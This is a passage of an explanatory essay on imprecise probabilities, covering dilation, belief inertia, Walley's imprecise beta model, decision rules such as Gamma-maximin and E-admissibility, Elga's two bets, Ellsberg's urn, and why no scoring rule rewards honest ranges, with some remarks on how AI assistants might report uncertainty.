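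Some of the strangeness may have nothing to do with credal sets. A sharp Bayesian who gives p a probability of 0.9 has to raise her probability of heads from 0.5 to 0.9 when she sees "p", which many people would also find surprising. Casey Hart and Michael Titelbaum suggest that people have poor intuitions about learning claims of the form "this is true if and only if that is". This would explain why the message seems irrelevant, but not why it is acceptable for a range to widen whichever message appears.

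### Why the functions have to disagree

The statisticians Teddy Seidenfeld and Larry Wasserman made the first systematic study of dilation in 1993. The definition starts from a partition, which is a list of possible results exactly one of which will occur. The partition dilates a claim if, for every result on the list,

lower probability after the result < lower probability before ≤ upper probability before < upper probability after the result.

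The old range, in other words, lies strictly inside every possible new one. For the painted coin, 0.1 < 0.5 ≤ 0.5 < 0.9 holds for both messages. (Seidenfeld and Wasserman called this "strict" dilation, because they also studied weaker kinds.)

Two events are positively correlated if learning that one has happened makes the other more likely, and negatively correlated if it makes the other less likely. Seeing "p" is positively correlated with heads for functions that give p more than 0.5, and negatively correlated for functions that give p less than 0.5. Dilation requires the set to contain both kinds of function. Suppose the forecaster had some evidence for p, so that x ran only from 0.6 to 0.9. Her probability for heads would then range from 0.6 to 0.9 after seeing "p", and from 0.1 to 0.4 after seeing "not p". Both ranges are wider than a single number, but neither contains 0.5, so she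 would learn whether heads was more likely than tails.

If a claim's lower probability falls after some result, the function that now gives the lowest value must have given the claim a higher value before, so the claim and the result are negatively correlated under that function. Likewise, if the upper probability rises, the claim and the result must be positively correlated under the function that now gives the highest value. If the claim and the result are independent under every function in the set, neither end of the range can move.

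In *Demystifying Dilation*, Pedersen and Wheeler proposed a condition meant to identify all cases of dilation and nothing else. For each possible result, the claim and the result must be negatively correlated under every probability function at or near the bottom of the new range, and positively correlated under every one at or near the top. The condition works for any claim that starts with a sharp probability, as heads does.

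They also state this condition for claims that start with a range, but it is not sufficient there. Suppose one result would lower a claim's probability from 0.65 to 0.45 on one function and raise it from 0.35 to 0.55 on another, while the opposite result, which is equally likely, would move the probabilities to 0.85 and 0.15. These two functions and all their averages meet the condition. Yet the first result narrows the range from 0.35–0.65 to 0.45–0.55, because the two functions swap order but end up closer together. Disagreement about the direction of a correlation is necessary for dilation, but when the starting range is wide, the correlations must also be strong enough to push its ends outwards.

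### Proper and improper dilation

Pedersen and Wheeler call dilation proper when the credal set correctly represents what the forecaster knows about how two events are connected, and improper when it doesn't.

The two drug trials from earlier can illustrate both. The forecaster gave the first drug a 60% chance of passing and the second a 70% chance. Because she didn't know how the two were connected, the chance that both would pass could be anywhere from 30% to 60%. If she learns that the second drug passed, she divides that range by 0.7, which gives the first drug a 43% to 86% chance. If she learns that the second drug failed, the range for the first is 0% to 100%. Her sharp 60% dilates either way, which seems right, because the second result might be very good or very bad news for the first drug and she cannot tell which.

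If she knew that the two trials were unrelated, the first drug's chance should stay at 60%. A credal set that still allowed every possible connection between them would dilate, but only because it left out something she knew, so she should correct the set. According to Pedersen and Wheeler, many supposed examples of mysterious dilation make the same mistake, because they describe two events as unconnected and then use a set that connects them.

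Pedersen and Wheeler's treatment of cases like White's is less convincing. In one version, someone tosses a fair coin and a mystery coin out of sight and truthfully reports only whether the two match. With the mystery coin from earlier, a report that they match would widen the fair coin's probability of heads from 0.5 to the range 0.05 to 0.95. Joyce accepted this because he thought the report was highly relevant evidence about the fair coin. Pedersen and Wheeler reply that when probabilities are imprecise, one event can be relevant to a second even if the second is irrelevant to the first. Learning how the fair coin landed may change the range for "they match" even if learning that they match leaves the fair coin at 0.5. They conclude that a forecaster can treat the report as irrelevant to the fair coin without being inconsistent, and that she should.

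They support this with a betting game. Whenever the coins match, the forecaster guesses how the fair coin landed, winning one euro if she is right and losing one if she is wrong. If she guesses by tossing another fair coin, she breaks even on average, whatever the mystery coin's bias. But she would break even this way whatever the probability of heads, so the game doesn't show that her probability should be 0.5. The arithmetic is also a problem for them. Any probability function that gives the mystery coin a 0.9 chance of heads, and treats the tosses as independent, must also give the fair coin a 0.9 chance of heads after a match. To keep the fair coin at 0.5, the forecaster has to drop that function or stop conditioning it on the match.

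### Reflection and free information

White's main complaint was that dilation violates Bas van Fraassen's reflection principle. According to this principle, a person's present credence should equal the average of the credences she might have later, weighted by how likely she is to have each. Someone who is sure that tomorrow she will rationally be 80% confident of rain should be 80% confident now. The forecaster watching the painted coin is sure that she will soon have a range from 0.1 to 0.9 for heads. The principle implies that she should have that range already, which would mean ignoring her knowledge that the coin is fair.

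Defenders of credal sets reply that the range is a bad summary of the set. Each function in the set obeys reflection. Under the function that gives p a probability of 0.9, the probability of heads is equally likely to end up at 0.9 or 0.1, and those average to 0.5. The two sets she might end up with give heads the same range, but they differ in where this function falls, which is at the top of the range after she sees "p" and at the bottom after she sees "not p". Her original state was also less precise than it looked, because her probability that the coin would land heads with "p" showing already ran from 0.05 to 0.45.

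This reply seems to me right about the believer, but it gives less comfort to anybody who receives only her range. 

A listener who hears "10% to 90%" after either message cannot tell the two states apart and no longer has the definite answer that was available before the message.

The second complaint is that dilation can give free information a negative value. In 1967 I. J. Good proved that a sharp Bayesian who maximises expected value never expects to do worse by looking at free evidence before she decides. But suppose the forecaster holds a ticket that pays $100 if White's coin landed heads, and somebody will offer her $40 for it after she has had the chance to look. If she doesn't look, the ticket is worth $50 according to every function in her set, and she keeps it. If she does look, its value ranges from $10 to $90 across the functions, and she will sell if she cautiously goes by the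 lowest value. Before looking, she expects a $10 loss from that sale according to every function, so she would pay up to $10 not to see the coin.

Paying to remain ignorant looks irrational, and some critics think this refutes credal sets. Others blame the updating rule. Henry Kyburg, for example, always used the most precise estimate the evidence supported, which prevents dilation but means giving up ordinary conditioning. The example also depends on how the forecaster makes decisions. She sells only because, after looking, she values the ticket by its worst case, so a different decision rule, or a firm plan made in advance, could save her the $10. Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele have argued that part of Good's result still holds for credal sets. At the least, a forecaster with a credal set cannot assume, as a sharp Bayesian can, that more evidence will help her.

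### Losing opinions without probabilities

Replacing sets of probability functions with another representation of belief does not necessarily avoid problems like dilation. Eva and Stern, in *Comparative Opinion Loss*, show that a similar problem arises for a person who has no numerical credences. They assume only that she can compare claims, as in "I am at least as confident in this as in that", and that she may sometimes decline to.

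In their example, an agent considers two coins. The first is fair, with heads and tails. The second has a black side and a grey side, and she knows nothing about its bias. She is equally confident of heads and tails, but she makes no comparison between black and grey because she has no evidence about them. She then learns that the first coin landed heads if and only if the second landed black, so only heads with black and tails with grey remain possible. To remain equally confident of heads and tails, she must have been equally confident of these two combinations from the start.

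Adding "heads with grey" to both combinations means she must be as confident of heads as of grey. Adding "tails with black" to both instead means she must be as confident of black as of tails. Since she is equally confident of heads and tails, she must be equally confident of black and grey, the comparison she had declined to make. So she has to give up her opinion that heads and tails are equally likely. Learning that the coins landed the other way round has the same effect, and she can work all this out in advance.

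The argument assumes that adding the same possibility to both sides preserves a comparison. Eva and Stern find that dropping this assumption doesn't help much, because she then loses her opinion in an even odder way, just by learning which side of the second coin landed up. They see three plausible ways out, each with a drawback. She could ignore the known chances of the fair coin, compare black and grey without evidence, or refuse to defer to an opinion she knows she will rationally hold later.

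A sharp Bayesian can take the second option and say that black and grey are equally likely, so the result doesn't show that credal sets are better than sharp probabilities. But it suggests that dilation is part of a larger problem for anyone who distinguishes having no opinion about two claims from being equally confident of both.

### Belief inertia

A credal set can also fail to respond to evidence that ought to move it. Suppose a forecaster has no idea whether a machine is faulty and gives "faulty" the full range of probabilities from 0 to 1. A test then comes back positive, a result nine times as likely if the machine is faulty as if it is sound. A probability function in the set that started at 0.5 moves to 0.9, and one that started at 0.1 moves to 0.5, but one that started at 0.01 only reaches 0.083. For any value between 0 and 1, some function started low enough to end up there. So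 although every function except the two at the ends has moved towards "faulty", the range is still 0 to 1, and more tests would not change that.

Isaac Levi discussed this problem, belief inertia, in 1980. Peter Walley was not troubled by it, because he thought that a range from 0 to 1 represented complete ignorance, "a rather trivial state of uncertainty", from which nobody should expect to learn much. He recommended starting with a set based on a few weak assumptions instead. In the machine example, an initial range of 0.1 to 0.9 would change to 0.5 to 0.99.

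Cutting off extreme starting values is not always enough, however, as Bradley shows with beta distributions. The sum a + b determines how slowly a beta distribution responds to new evidence, because it acts like a number of tosses the forecaster has already seen. It is 2 for Beta(1,1) and 100 for Beta(50,50). Suppose a credal set contains every beta distribution whose starting probability of heads lies between 0.1 and 0.9, with no limit on the sum. After 300 heads in 400 tosses, a distribution that started at 0.1 with a sum of one million has moved only to 0.1003. Given enough tosses, its probability of heads would come arbitrarily close to the coin's true chance. But the set always contains distributions with larger sums that have moved even less, so the set's range never becomes narrower than 0.1 to 0.9.

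### The imprecise beta model

Walley's solution was to limit stubbornness and leave the starting probabilities alone. In his imprecise beta model, the forecaster picks a positive number s and includes every beta distribution for which a + b equals s. Since a can lie anywhere between 0 and s, the starting probability of heads, a/s, can lie anywhere between 0 and 1. After k heads in n tosses, each function gives the next toss a probability of heads of (a + k)/(s + n). The lowest value comes from letting a approach 0 and the highest from letting it approach s, so the range is

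[k/(n + s), (k + s)/(n + s)].

The lower end of the range is the proportion of heads after adding s imaginary tosses that all landed tails, and the upper end is the proportion if they all landed heads. With s = 2, the range before any real tosses is 0/2 to 2/2, or 0 to 1. After 3 heads in 4 tosses it is 3/6 to 5/6, or 0.5 to about 0.833. After 300 heads in 400 tosses it is 300/402 to 302/402, or about 0.746 to 0.751. Three quarters of the tosses landed heads in both cases, but the second range is narrower because there is more evidence.

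Here the width is s/(n + s), which depends only on the number of tosses and shrinks with each one. Credal sets in general have no such simple relationship between width and amount of evidence, as dilation shows. To test whether a language model's stated ranges respond to evidence, one could check whether they narrow in this way as the prompt includes more examples.

The model also shows that an initial range doesn't reveal how a set of probabilities will respond to evidence. Walley's set and Bradley's stubborn set can both start with a range from 0 to 1 for heads, but only Walley's can narrow. Anyone who hears "somewhere between 0% and 100%" would have to ask what the forecaster would say after ten tosses to learn which kind of set the forecaster has.

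### The price of choosing s

Nothing in the evidence fixes the value of s, and with few tosses it makes a large difference:

| Evidence | s = 1 | s = 2 | s = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tosses | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| 3 heads in 4 tosses | 0.600 to 0.800 | 0.500 to 0.833 | 0.214 to 0.929 |
| 300 heads in 400 tosses | 0.748 to 0.751 | 0.746 to 0.751 | 0.732 to 0.756 |

A forecaster who wants a range no wider than 0.1 needs 9 tosses if s is 1 and 90 if s is 10. The choice of s matters a great deal when evidence is thin, which is when people want a range, but hardly at all after 400 tosses.

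Choosing s commits the forecaster to a way of learning from future evidence, which is the kind of commitment Joyce objected to in sharp probabilities. Walley's imprecise model still requires one fewer choice, because his forecaster chooses only how slowly the probabilities respond to evidence, while a sharp Bayesian must also choose a starting probability.

Clinton Castro and Casey Hart argue that anyone who adopts credal sets to avoid arbitrary choices should keep every function consistent with the evidence, including those that new evidence barely changes, and will then be unable to learn. Bradley answers that a forecaster may set a limit according to her attitude to risk, choosing a small s if she is willing to draw conclusions early and a large one if she is more cautious. She might, for instance, require that 3 heads in 4 tosses raise the lower probability of heads to at least 0.5, which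 limits s to 2 or less. This answer is sensible, but it gives up part of the appeal of credal sets. Two forecasters with the same evidence may report different ranges, and a listener needs to know how cautious each one is to compare them.

Sarah Moss proposes a different kind of remedy, a global constraint, which applies to the credal set as a whole rather than to each member. She argues that rational people should not have credal sets that are unable to learn. The requirement that a range must narrow after a hundred tosses is global, because no single function has a range. Bradley objects that a limit on s is enough for coins, and that one can check it for each function separately. He also points out that a set may start with the full range for heads and still learn, so a wide range is not itself the problem.

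Bradley is right that the rule need not be global, at least for coins, but the reason for adopting it still seems to be global. A single function with a sum of one million learns slowly, but it does learn. The problem arises when a set puts no limit on how slowly its members can learn.

The imprecise beta model also requires outcomes that can be counted. It treats the tosses as interchangeable, so only the number of heads matters, not their order. Someone asking whether a ceasefire will hold has no obvious values for k and n. She could count earlier ceasefires, but she would have to decide which were similar enough to include, and that decision could affect her range more than the choice of s.

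### When an assistant's range widens

Suppose a user asks an AI assistant how likely the first drug is to pass its trial, and the assistant answers 60%. The user then uploads a report that the second drug has passed, and the assistant changes its answer to a range of 43% to 86%. To the user, a relevant document seems to have made the assistant know less. She may decide that the document was worthless or that the assistant has made a mistake.

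If the assistant uses a credal set like the one for the two trials, neither is true. The report is relevant, but the assistant has no evidence about which way it points. Pedersen and Wheeler regard proper dilation as a warning that an unknown connection between two events has started to matter. The range alone doesn't convey that warning, because it can also widen for other reasons. For example, the document might contradict something the assistant had relied on, or the assistant might simply have generated different text the second time.

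The user could learn more by asking what the range would have been if the second drug had failed. In a case of dilation, that range is also wider than the original, at 0% to 100%. If the report had merely conflicted with earlier evidence, the opposite result might well have narrowed the range. She could also ask what would narrow the range now, such as learning how the two drugs work. If they work in the same way, the second drug's success should raise the first drug's chances above 60%. If they rest on rival theories of the disease, it should lower them below 60%. An assistant that assumed the trials were independent would have answered 60% both before and after reading the report, and the user would have had no reason to ask either question.

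## Making decisions with a set of probabilities

A user who hears that the first drug has a 43% to 86% chance of passing its trial may still have to decide whether to invest in it. Suppose she gains $100 if it passes and loses $100 if it fails. When the assistant's answer was a sharp 60%, the investment had an expected value (the average of the two outcomes weighted by their probabilities) of $20, so by standard decision theory she should have invested. With a range of 43% to 86%, the expected value runs from −$14 to $72. Investing has a higher expected value than keeping the money under some functions in the credal set and a lower one under others, so the set doesn't rank the two options.

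Overlapping ranges don't always have this effect. In the local election, a $100 ticket on Boyd is worth more than one on Ames under all three functions, so the forecaster should prefer the Boyd ticket. But under the three functions in turn, a ticket on Ames is worth $10, $30 and $40, and a ticket on Cole is worth $60, $30 and $10. Neither is worth more under all three, and, as with Kaplan's extra cent, adding $5 in cash to the Ames ticket would not change that.

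Jon Williamson objects that credal sets leave people unable to choose in cases like this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that one reason for using sets was to represent people who can't rank their options. That is a fair defence of the sets, but the forecaster still has to act, so she needs a decision rule.

### Three decision rules

Under Gamma-maximin (Gamma is a common symbol for the credal set), she finds each option's lowest expected value across the set and picks the option for which it is highest. Gärdenfors and Sahlin, who devised the tennis example, recommended a version of this rule. Under E-admissibility, which Levi favoured, she may pick any option that has the highest expected value under at least one probability function in the set.

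The Hurwicz rule, named after the economist Leonid Hurwicz, mixes the worst and best cases. She chooses a weight w between 0 and 1 and ranks each option by

w × (worst expected value) + (1 − w) × (best expected value).

If w is 1, this is Gamma-maximin. If w is 0, she goes by the best case alone.

Troffaes (2007), in *Decision Making Under Uncertainty Using Imprecise Probabilities*, compares several rules on a coin whose chance of heads lies between 0.28 and 0.70. Four of the options in that example are enough to separate these three rules:

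| Option | Pays if heads | Pays if tails | Worst expected value | Best expected value | Hurwicz value, w = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads ticket | $4 | $0 | $1.12 | $2.80 | $1.96 |
| Tails ticket | $0 | $4 | $1.20 | $2.88 | $2.04 |
| Mixed ticket | $3 | $2 | $2.28 | $2.70 | $2.49 |
| Cash | $2.35 | $2.35 | $2.35 | $2.35 | $2.35 |

Under Gamma-maximin, she takes the cash because $2.35 is more than the worst expected value of any ticket. Under the Hurwicz rule with equal weights, she takes the mixed ticket, as she would for any w between 1/7 and 5/6. She would take the tails ticket if w were smaller and the cash if it were larger.

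E-admissibility permits all three tickets. The tails ticket is best if the chance of heads is below 0.4, the mixed ticket is best between 0.4 and 2/3, and the heads ticket is best above 2/3. E-admissibility excludes the cash because, whatever the chance of heads, some ticket has a higher expected value. Gamma-maximin therefore leads her to the one option that no function in her set ranks first, though the functions disagree about which ticket beats the cash. A looser rule called maximality excludes an option only if a single rival beats it under every function, so it would permit the cash as well as the tickets.

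The rules also differ in how far they narrow the options for someone who knows very little. Gamma-maximin usually selects a single option even under complete ignorance. E-admissibility can leave several, and the list can only get shorter as evidence shrinks the credal set. If she learned that the chance of heads was at least 0.5, for example, the tails ticket would drop out.

### Elga's two bets

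Elga argues that no decision rule for imprecise credences is satisfactory, and concludes that perfectly rational credences are always sharp. In his example, a bookmaker tells a forecaster that he will offer her two bets on a claim H, one right after the other. Bet A wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 if it is false. Bet B wins $15 if H is false and loses $10 if it is true. She cares only about money, values every dollar equally, and will learn nothing about H between the offers. If she accepts both bets, she will win one and lose the other, for a certain profit of $5.

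If H has a probability of p, bet A has an expected value of 15p − 10(1 − p), or 25p − 10, and bet B has an expected value of 15 − 25p. A forecaster with a sharp credence therefore accepts bet A if p is above 0.4 and bet B if p is below 0.6. Every probability is above 0.4 or below 0.6, so she always accepts at least one bet.

If her range for H is 0.1 to 0.9, each bet has an expected value between −$7.50 and $12.50. E-admissibility permits her to refuse bet A, because one function gives H a probability of only 0.1, and then to refuse bet B, because another gives it 0.9. No single function supports both refusals, and she ends up with nothing when she could have had $5 by accepting both bets.

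Elga assumes that a perfectly rational person would never refuse both bets. He admits that he has no further argument for this, and asks readers to picture somebody refusing both while knowing in advance that both will be offered.

She could avoid the problem by betting as if her probability were the midpoint of her range. Elga replies that this would defeat the purpose of having a range. If her range for toothpaste is 10% to 80%, she would have to value a $100 ticket on toothpaste at exactly $45. If her evidence is too thin to support a probability of exactly 45%, it also seems too thin to support that price.

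People who follow the midpoint rule may also bet in ways that no sharp Bayesian would. *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (Elga, 2012) credits the philosopher Sarah Moss with finding this fault. Suppose a forecaster knows nothing about three candidates except that one of them will win. Her range for each is 0 to 1, so the midpoint is 50% for all three. She would pay up to $50 for a ticket that pays $100 if a particular candidate wins, so she could spend $150 on three tickets that are certain to pay $100 in total.

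In his errata, Elga also withdraws one of his original criticisms. He had said that Gamma-maximin often permits refusing both bets, but a forecaster who follows the rule and thinks ahead will accept both. If she has accepted bet A, she will accept bet B too, because that guarantees her $5, while refusing it leaves her with a worst expected value of −$7.50. If she has refused bet A, she will also refuse bet B, because its worst expected value is −$7.50 and refusing it leaves her with $0. She can therefore see before the first offer that accepting bet A will lead to a certain $5 and refusing it will lead to nothing, so she accepts.

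Chandler's *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp* proves that a forecaster who follows Gamma-maximin never refuses both bets, whatever her range. The proof assumes that she is sure she will remember her first choice, keep the same beliefs about H and follow the rule again. Even with these assumptions, she may refuse both under E-admissibility. But Gamma-maximin has its own drawback, since it is the cautious rule that made it worth paying up to $10 not to see White's painted coin.

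Mahtani (2016), in *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour*, objects that people with imprecise credences can't predict their own choices that well. Someone might accept a bet on rain in London on a whim, then refuse the same bet five minutes later if the bookmaker came back to say that the betting slips had blown away. Mahtani considers this instability typical of imprecise credences, so a defence of them that assumes stable choices misdescribes the people who have them.

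Mahtani's objection is weaker for some software. A program that applies Gamma-maximin to a stored credal set can calculate exactly what it will do next, but a language model that samples its answers may be as unpredictable as Mahtani's bettor.

### Other replies and what they cost

The forecaster could choose a plan for both bets at the start. Accepting both is worth $5 under every function, and refusing both is worth nothing, so she rules out refusing both. Accepting only bet A is best if p is above 0.6, and accepting only bet B is best if p is below 0.4, so she may still choose any of the other three plans. If her plan begins with refusing bet A, she must then accept bet B.

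Elga objects to this with the case of Sally, who also cares only about money. In one situation, Sally has just refused bet A and must decide whether to take bet B. In another, she is only ever offered bet B. Her beliefs about H and the amounts she could win or lose on bet B are the same in both situations, so Elga sees no reason why she should be free to refuse it in the second but not in the first. He thinks a bare rule against breaking plans is about as plausible as a bare rule against breaking mirrors. Resolute choice theorists, who defend planning, reply that people who keep to their plans sometimes do better by their own standards.

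Under a related proposal, Sally should change her beliefs to fit her choices. If she refused bet A, her range for H would narrow to between 0.1 and 0.4, and every probability function left in the set would favour bet B. But under the same proposal, someone who decided to wear a poncho should become confident that it will rain, even though her choice of clothes is no evidence about the weather.

Moss's own solution is that a person with imprecise credences must identify with one function in her set whenever she acts, and may identify with a different one later. In her example, a woman cannot tell whether her elderly mother would be happier living with her or with her sister in a distant city. One day she concludes that her mother would be happier with her, and refuses to trade five local bus tickets for 5,000 frequent flyer miles. The next morning she leans towards her sister, and refuses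 to trade 5,000 miles for six bus tickets. Like the forecaster who refuses both bets, she has passed up a sure gain, since the two trades together would have left her with an extra bus ticket. But Moss argues that she has only changed her mind in a familiar and rational way.

In *Imprecise Credences and Acceptance*, Lennertz (2022) explains identifying with a function as accepting a probability, that is, taking it for granted when deciding what to do. A person can accept a probability of 0.7 without having a credence of 0.7. On this account, a person who turns down both of Elga's bets is usually irrational because few people can change their minds so quickly and easily. This difficulty would do little to stop software from turning down both bets, since software could switch functions between them without effort. Moss also offers no general rule about which function to identify with, so her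 account gives little help to someone who wants advice.

A defender of credal sets can also reject Elga's premise and say that refusing both bets is sometimes permissible. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue that people with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable sequences of decisions. As the Stanford Encyclopedia recounts, they think Elga's argument proves too much, because it would also require people to be able to rank every pair of careers. Someone who can't rank a career in music against one in law can likewise make a series of choices between such goods that leaves her worse off than she needed to be.

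Anyone who gives this reply must accept that a person may knowingly pass up $5. Levi accepted this because he thought the alternative would impose "an excessive rigidity" on people's judgments over time.

The view that credences should be sharp also faces a problem. Mahtani points out that ordinary, sensible people make unstable bets all the time, yet hardly any would turn down both of Elga's bets. If sharp credences require stable betting, nearly everyone is irrational in the everyday sense. If they don't, having sharp credences doesn't explain why refusing both bets would be foolish.

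Planning seems to require the smallest concession of the replies. The forecaster keeps her range, never misses the $5, and only has to let an earlier choice affect a later one, which most people are comfortable doing. If that is right, Elga's bets show that someone with a credal set must sometimes consider her decisions together, whereas a sharp Bayesian can safely decide on these bets one at a time. An AI assistant with a credal set that advises on each bet in a separate conversation, with no memory of the first, could defensibly advise against both bets and make its user miss the $5.

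### Ellsberg's urn

Sud (2014) also rejects Elga's claim that no adequate rule exists, and Susanna Rinard has proposed another decision theory for credal sets. Bradley argues that Sud's, Rinard's and Moss's theories all have trouble with a version of a problem that Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961.

An urn contains 90 marbles. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Suppose each of these bets pays $90 if it wins:

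| Winning colours | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Red | $30 |
| Blue | $0 to $60 |
| Red or yellow | $30 to $90 |
| Blue or yellow | $60 |

Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, and would also rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No sharp probabilities fit both preferences. The first requires red to be more likely than blue, and the second requires the reverse, because yellow appears in both of its bets. Gamma-maximin produces both preferences, because $30 for red is better than a worst case of $0 for blue, and $60 for "blue or yellow" is better than a worst case of $30 for "red or yellow". The Hurwicz rule also produces both if w is above 0.5.

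These choices are evidence that people avoid unknown chances. Many experiments have found the same pattern, though some suggest it is less common than researchers usually assume. How common the choices are does not settle whether they are rational. Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein think people are applying a habit that serves them well in ordinary life, where someone who offers a bet with unknown odds may well have rigged it. A Bayesian with sharp probabilities who suspected rigging could make the same choices.

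### Who should choose the number?

In the Hurwicz rule, the worst and best expected values depend on the evidence and on what is at stake, but the weight w, which Mahtani calls an "optimism quotient", depends on the person making the decision. An AI system may have a lot of information about a coin or a ceasefire but none about how its user feels about unknown chances. This suggests that the AI system should supply the beliefs and the user should supply the attitude to ambiguity.

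An adviser who turns a range into one number before reporting it has therefore made part of the user's choice. In Troffaes's coin example, a user who maximises expected value will take the tails ticket if she hears "30%" for heads, the mixed ticket if she hears "50%", and the heads ticket if she hears "69%". All three numbers lie inside the range the evidence supports. A very cautious user who heard the whole range might take the cash, but she would not take it after hearing any single number.

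Sharp Bayesians can deny that the adviser has deprived her of anything by saying that caution belongs in the values she attaches to the outcomes. If losing $10 would mean missing a meal, she can count that loss as worse than a $15 gain is good, and then she needs only one probability. On this view, a further dislike of unknown chances is a mistake, and an adviser has no duty to accommodate it. The position is consistent, but an AI system that acts on it settles the dispute over Ellsberg's urn for all its users, many of whom would choose differently.

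There is also a practical case for reporting one number. Many forms and spreadsheets accept nothing else, and few people could say what value of w they want. Somebody has to reduce the range to a number, and the adviser, who has seen the evidence, may do it better than a user who sees only the endpoints. As Carr pointed out, a bare range doesn't show whether the values near the middle are more plausible than those at the edges. A user who receives one may just take the midpoint, with the faults of the midpoint rule.

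These are good reasons for an adviser to offer a number, but they don't justify hiding the range behind it. Suppose an insurer must set one premium to cover a $1,000 loss, and the evidence puts the chance of the loss between 20% and 60%. Leaving aside costs and profit, the premium could be anywhere from $200 to $600. If the adviser reports only "40%", the insurer's managers may charge $400 without realising that they had to decide how much unknown risk to bear.

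The adviser can safely leave out the range when the same option is best under every function in the set. A user choosing between tickets on Boyd and Ames needs to know only that Boyd is ahead. But the adviser must know the user's options to recognise such cases, and a system asked only for a probability often doesn't know them.

The division of labour is hardest to maintain when an AI agent trades or makes purchases for its user, because the agent acts on its forecast before she can apply her own attitude to ambiguity. She would have to tell the agent beforehand how cautious to be. The agent could make this easier by asking her about a concrete choice, such as whether she would take the cash or the mixed ticket, instead of a value of w.

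## Why no ordinary scoring rule rewards an honest range

If users need to see a forecaster's whole range, whoever pays or trains her needs a way to reward her for reporting it honestly. The Brier score rewards honest reporting of a single probability, so it is natural to try extending it to a lower and an upper probability.

In *Forecasting with Imprecise Probabilities* (2011), Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane first extend scoring to ranges by using whichever end turns out to be closer to the truth. If a forecaster reports a range from p to q, her penalty is (1 − q)² if the event happens and p² if it does not. Reporting 0 to 1 therefore guarantees a penalty of zero, the lowest possible, so she should report that range for every event, even the toss of a coin she knows to be fair.

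Another attempt adds a penalty for width. If this penalty equals the width of the range, a report of 0.25 to 0.75 receives a total penalty of 1/16 + 1/2, or 9/16, whether or not the event happens. A report of 0.5 receives only 1/4. The forecaster should now report 0.5 even if she knows only that the chance lies between 0.25 and 0.75.

A smaller penalty may not strike the right balance. The table shows the penalties for five reports centred on 0.5, which are the same whether or not the event happens.

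| Report | Favourable end, no charge | With a charge equal to the width | With a charge of a quarter of the width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2500 | 0.2500 | 0.2500 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.1600 | 0.3600 | 0.2100 |
| 0.25 to 0.75 | 0.0625 | 0.5625 | 0.1875 |
| 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.0100 | 0.8100 | 0.2100 |
| 0 to 1 | 0.0000 | 1.0000 | 0.2500 |

With the smaller penalty, the range from 0.25 to 0.75 scores best of the five for every forecaster, including one who knows that the coin is fair. Changing the penalty can change which width scores best, but that width still doesn't depend on the forecaster's evidence.

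A third idea is to score each end of the range separately and add the two penalties. In the version that Seidenfeld and colleagues examine, a forecaster who is completely ignorant and honestly reports 0 to 1 gets a total penalty of 2, whatever happens. If she reports 0.5 instead, her penalty is 1.5.

Seidenfeld and colleagues prove that no scoring rule is strictly proper for ranges if its penalties are real numbers and vary continuously with the report, meaning that a tiny change in the range never makes the penalty jump (Proposition 5). Under any such rule, some forecaster with an honest range could do at least as well by reporting something else. The proof makes only weak assumptions about how she chooses. It assumes that she maximises expected value when her credences are sharp, and that she counts a report as acceptable compared with a rival if its penalty is no larger than the rival's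 whatever happens.

### A curve with no room for ranges

A scoring rule gives any report about a single claim two possible penalties, one that applies if the claim is true and one that applies if it is false. We can plot the first penalty on the horizontal axis of a graph and the second on the vertical axis. The best point is the bottom left corner, where both penalties are zero.

Under the Brier score, the sharp reports form a curve on this graph. A report of 0 is at (1, 0), a report of 1 is at (0, 1), and between them the curve bends towards the origin, passing through (0.25, 0.25) for a report of 0.5.

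A scoring rule also has to assign each range a point on the graph. If that point is below the curve, the range gets a lower penalty than some sharp report, whether the claim is true or false. A forecaster who sincerely believes that sharp probability would then do better to report the range. Scoring the favourable end had this problem because it put the range 0 to 1 in the corner, where there is no penalty either way.

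If the rule puts a range above the curve, some sharp report gets a lower penalty whether or not the event happens, so a forecaster who holds the range should report that number instead. The full penalty for width had this effect, since it put the range 0.25 to 0.75 above the curve, at (0.5625, 0.5625).

The only other possibility is that the range's score lies on the curve. The range then gets the same score as some sharp probability, whatever happens, so the forecaster gains nothing by reporting the range instead of that probability.

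Betting does not avoid the problem. The statistician Bruno de Finetti turned from bets to the Brier score partly because bettors have reasons to misstate their beliefs. In an example from Seidenfeld and colleagues, a bookmaker thinks an event is 50% likely but expects her customer to think it 75% likely, so she sets her price at 70%. The usual way to find lower and upper probabilities through betting is to let her set separate buying and selling prices, but she can then set them further apart than her beliefs justify and hold out for better terms.

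### Schoenfield's proof

Schoenfield reaches a related conclusion without assuming that the scoring rule is strictly proper. She asks how accurate a state of belief is, not what a forecaster should report. Her scores range from 0 for the least accurate states to 1 for the most accurate, but subtracting them from 1 turns them into penalties without changing the proof.

Schoenfield makes three assumptions. Extension requires that, for sharp credences, the measure give certainty in the truth the smallest penalty and certainty in a falsehood the largest, with no jumps in between. Boundedness requires every penalty to lie between 0 and 1. The third, Probabilistic Admissibility, is that no state dominates one made up of probability functions, whether it contains one function or many. One state dominates another if its penalty is smaller in at least one outcome and larger in none. Defenders of credal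 sets have a reason to accept this third assumption, because they think any such set could be the right response to some evidence, and it would be odd if another state dominated the right response.

Now take any imprecise state about the mystery coin, and suppose its penalty is 0.3 if the coin lands heads.

1. If the coin lands heads, the penalties for sharp credences run from 0, for a credence of 1 in heads, to 1, for a credence of 0. There are no jumps, so some sharp credence has a penalty of exactly 0.3. Under the Brier score, it is about 0.452.
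2. Suppose the coin lands tails and the imprecise state has a smaller penalty than this sharp credence. Since the two tied on heads, the imprecise state dominates the sharp one, which Probabilistic Admissibility rules out.
3. Suppose instead that the imprecise state has a larger penalty on tails. Then the sharp credence dominates it, which Probabilistic Admissibility also rules out.
4. The two penalties must therefore be equal on tails as well. Under the Brier score, both are about 0.205.

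The same steps work for any penalty between 0 and 1, so for every imprecise state about a single claim, there is a sharp probability that is exactly as accurate whether the claim is true or false. Schoenfield notes that the statistician Dennis Lindley proved a related result in 1982, showing how to convert reported lower and upper bounds into probabilities.

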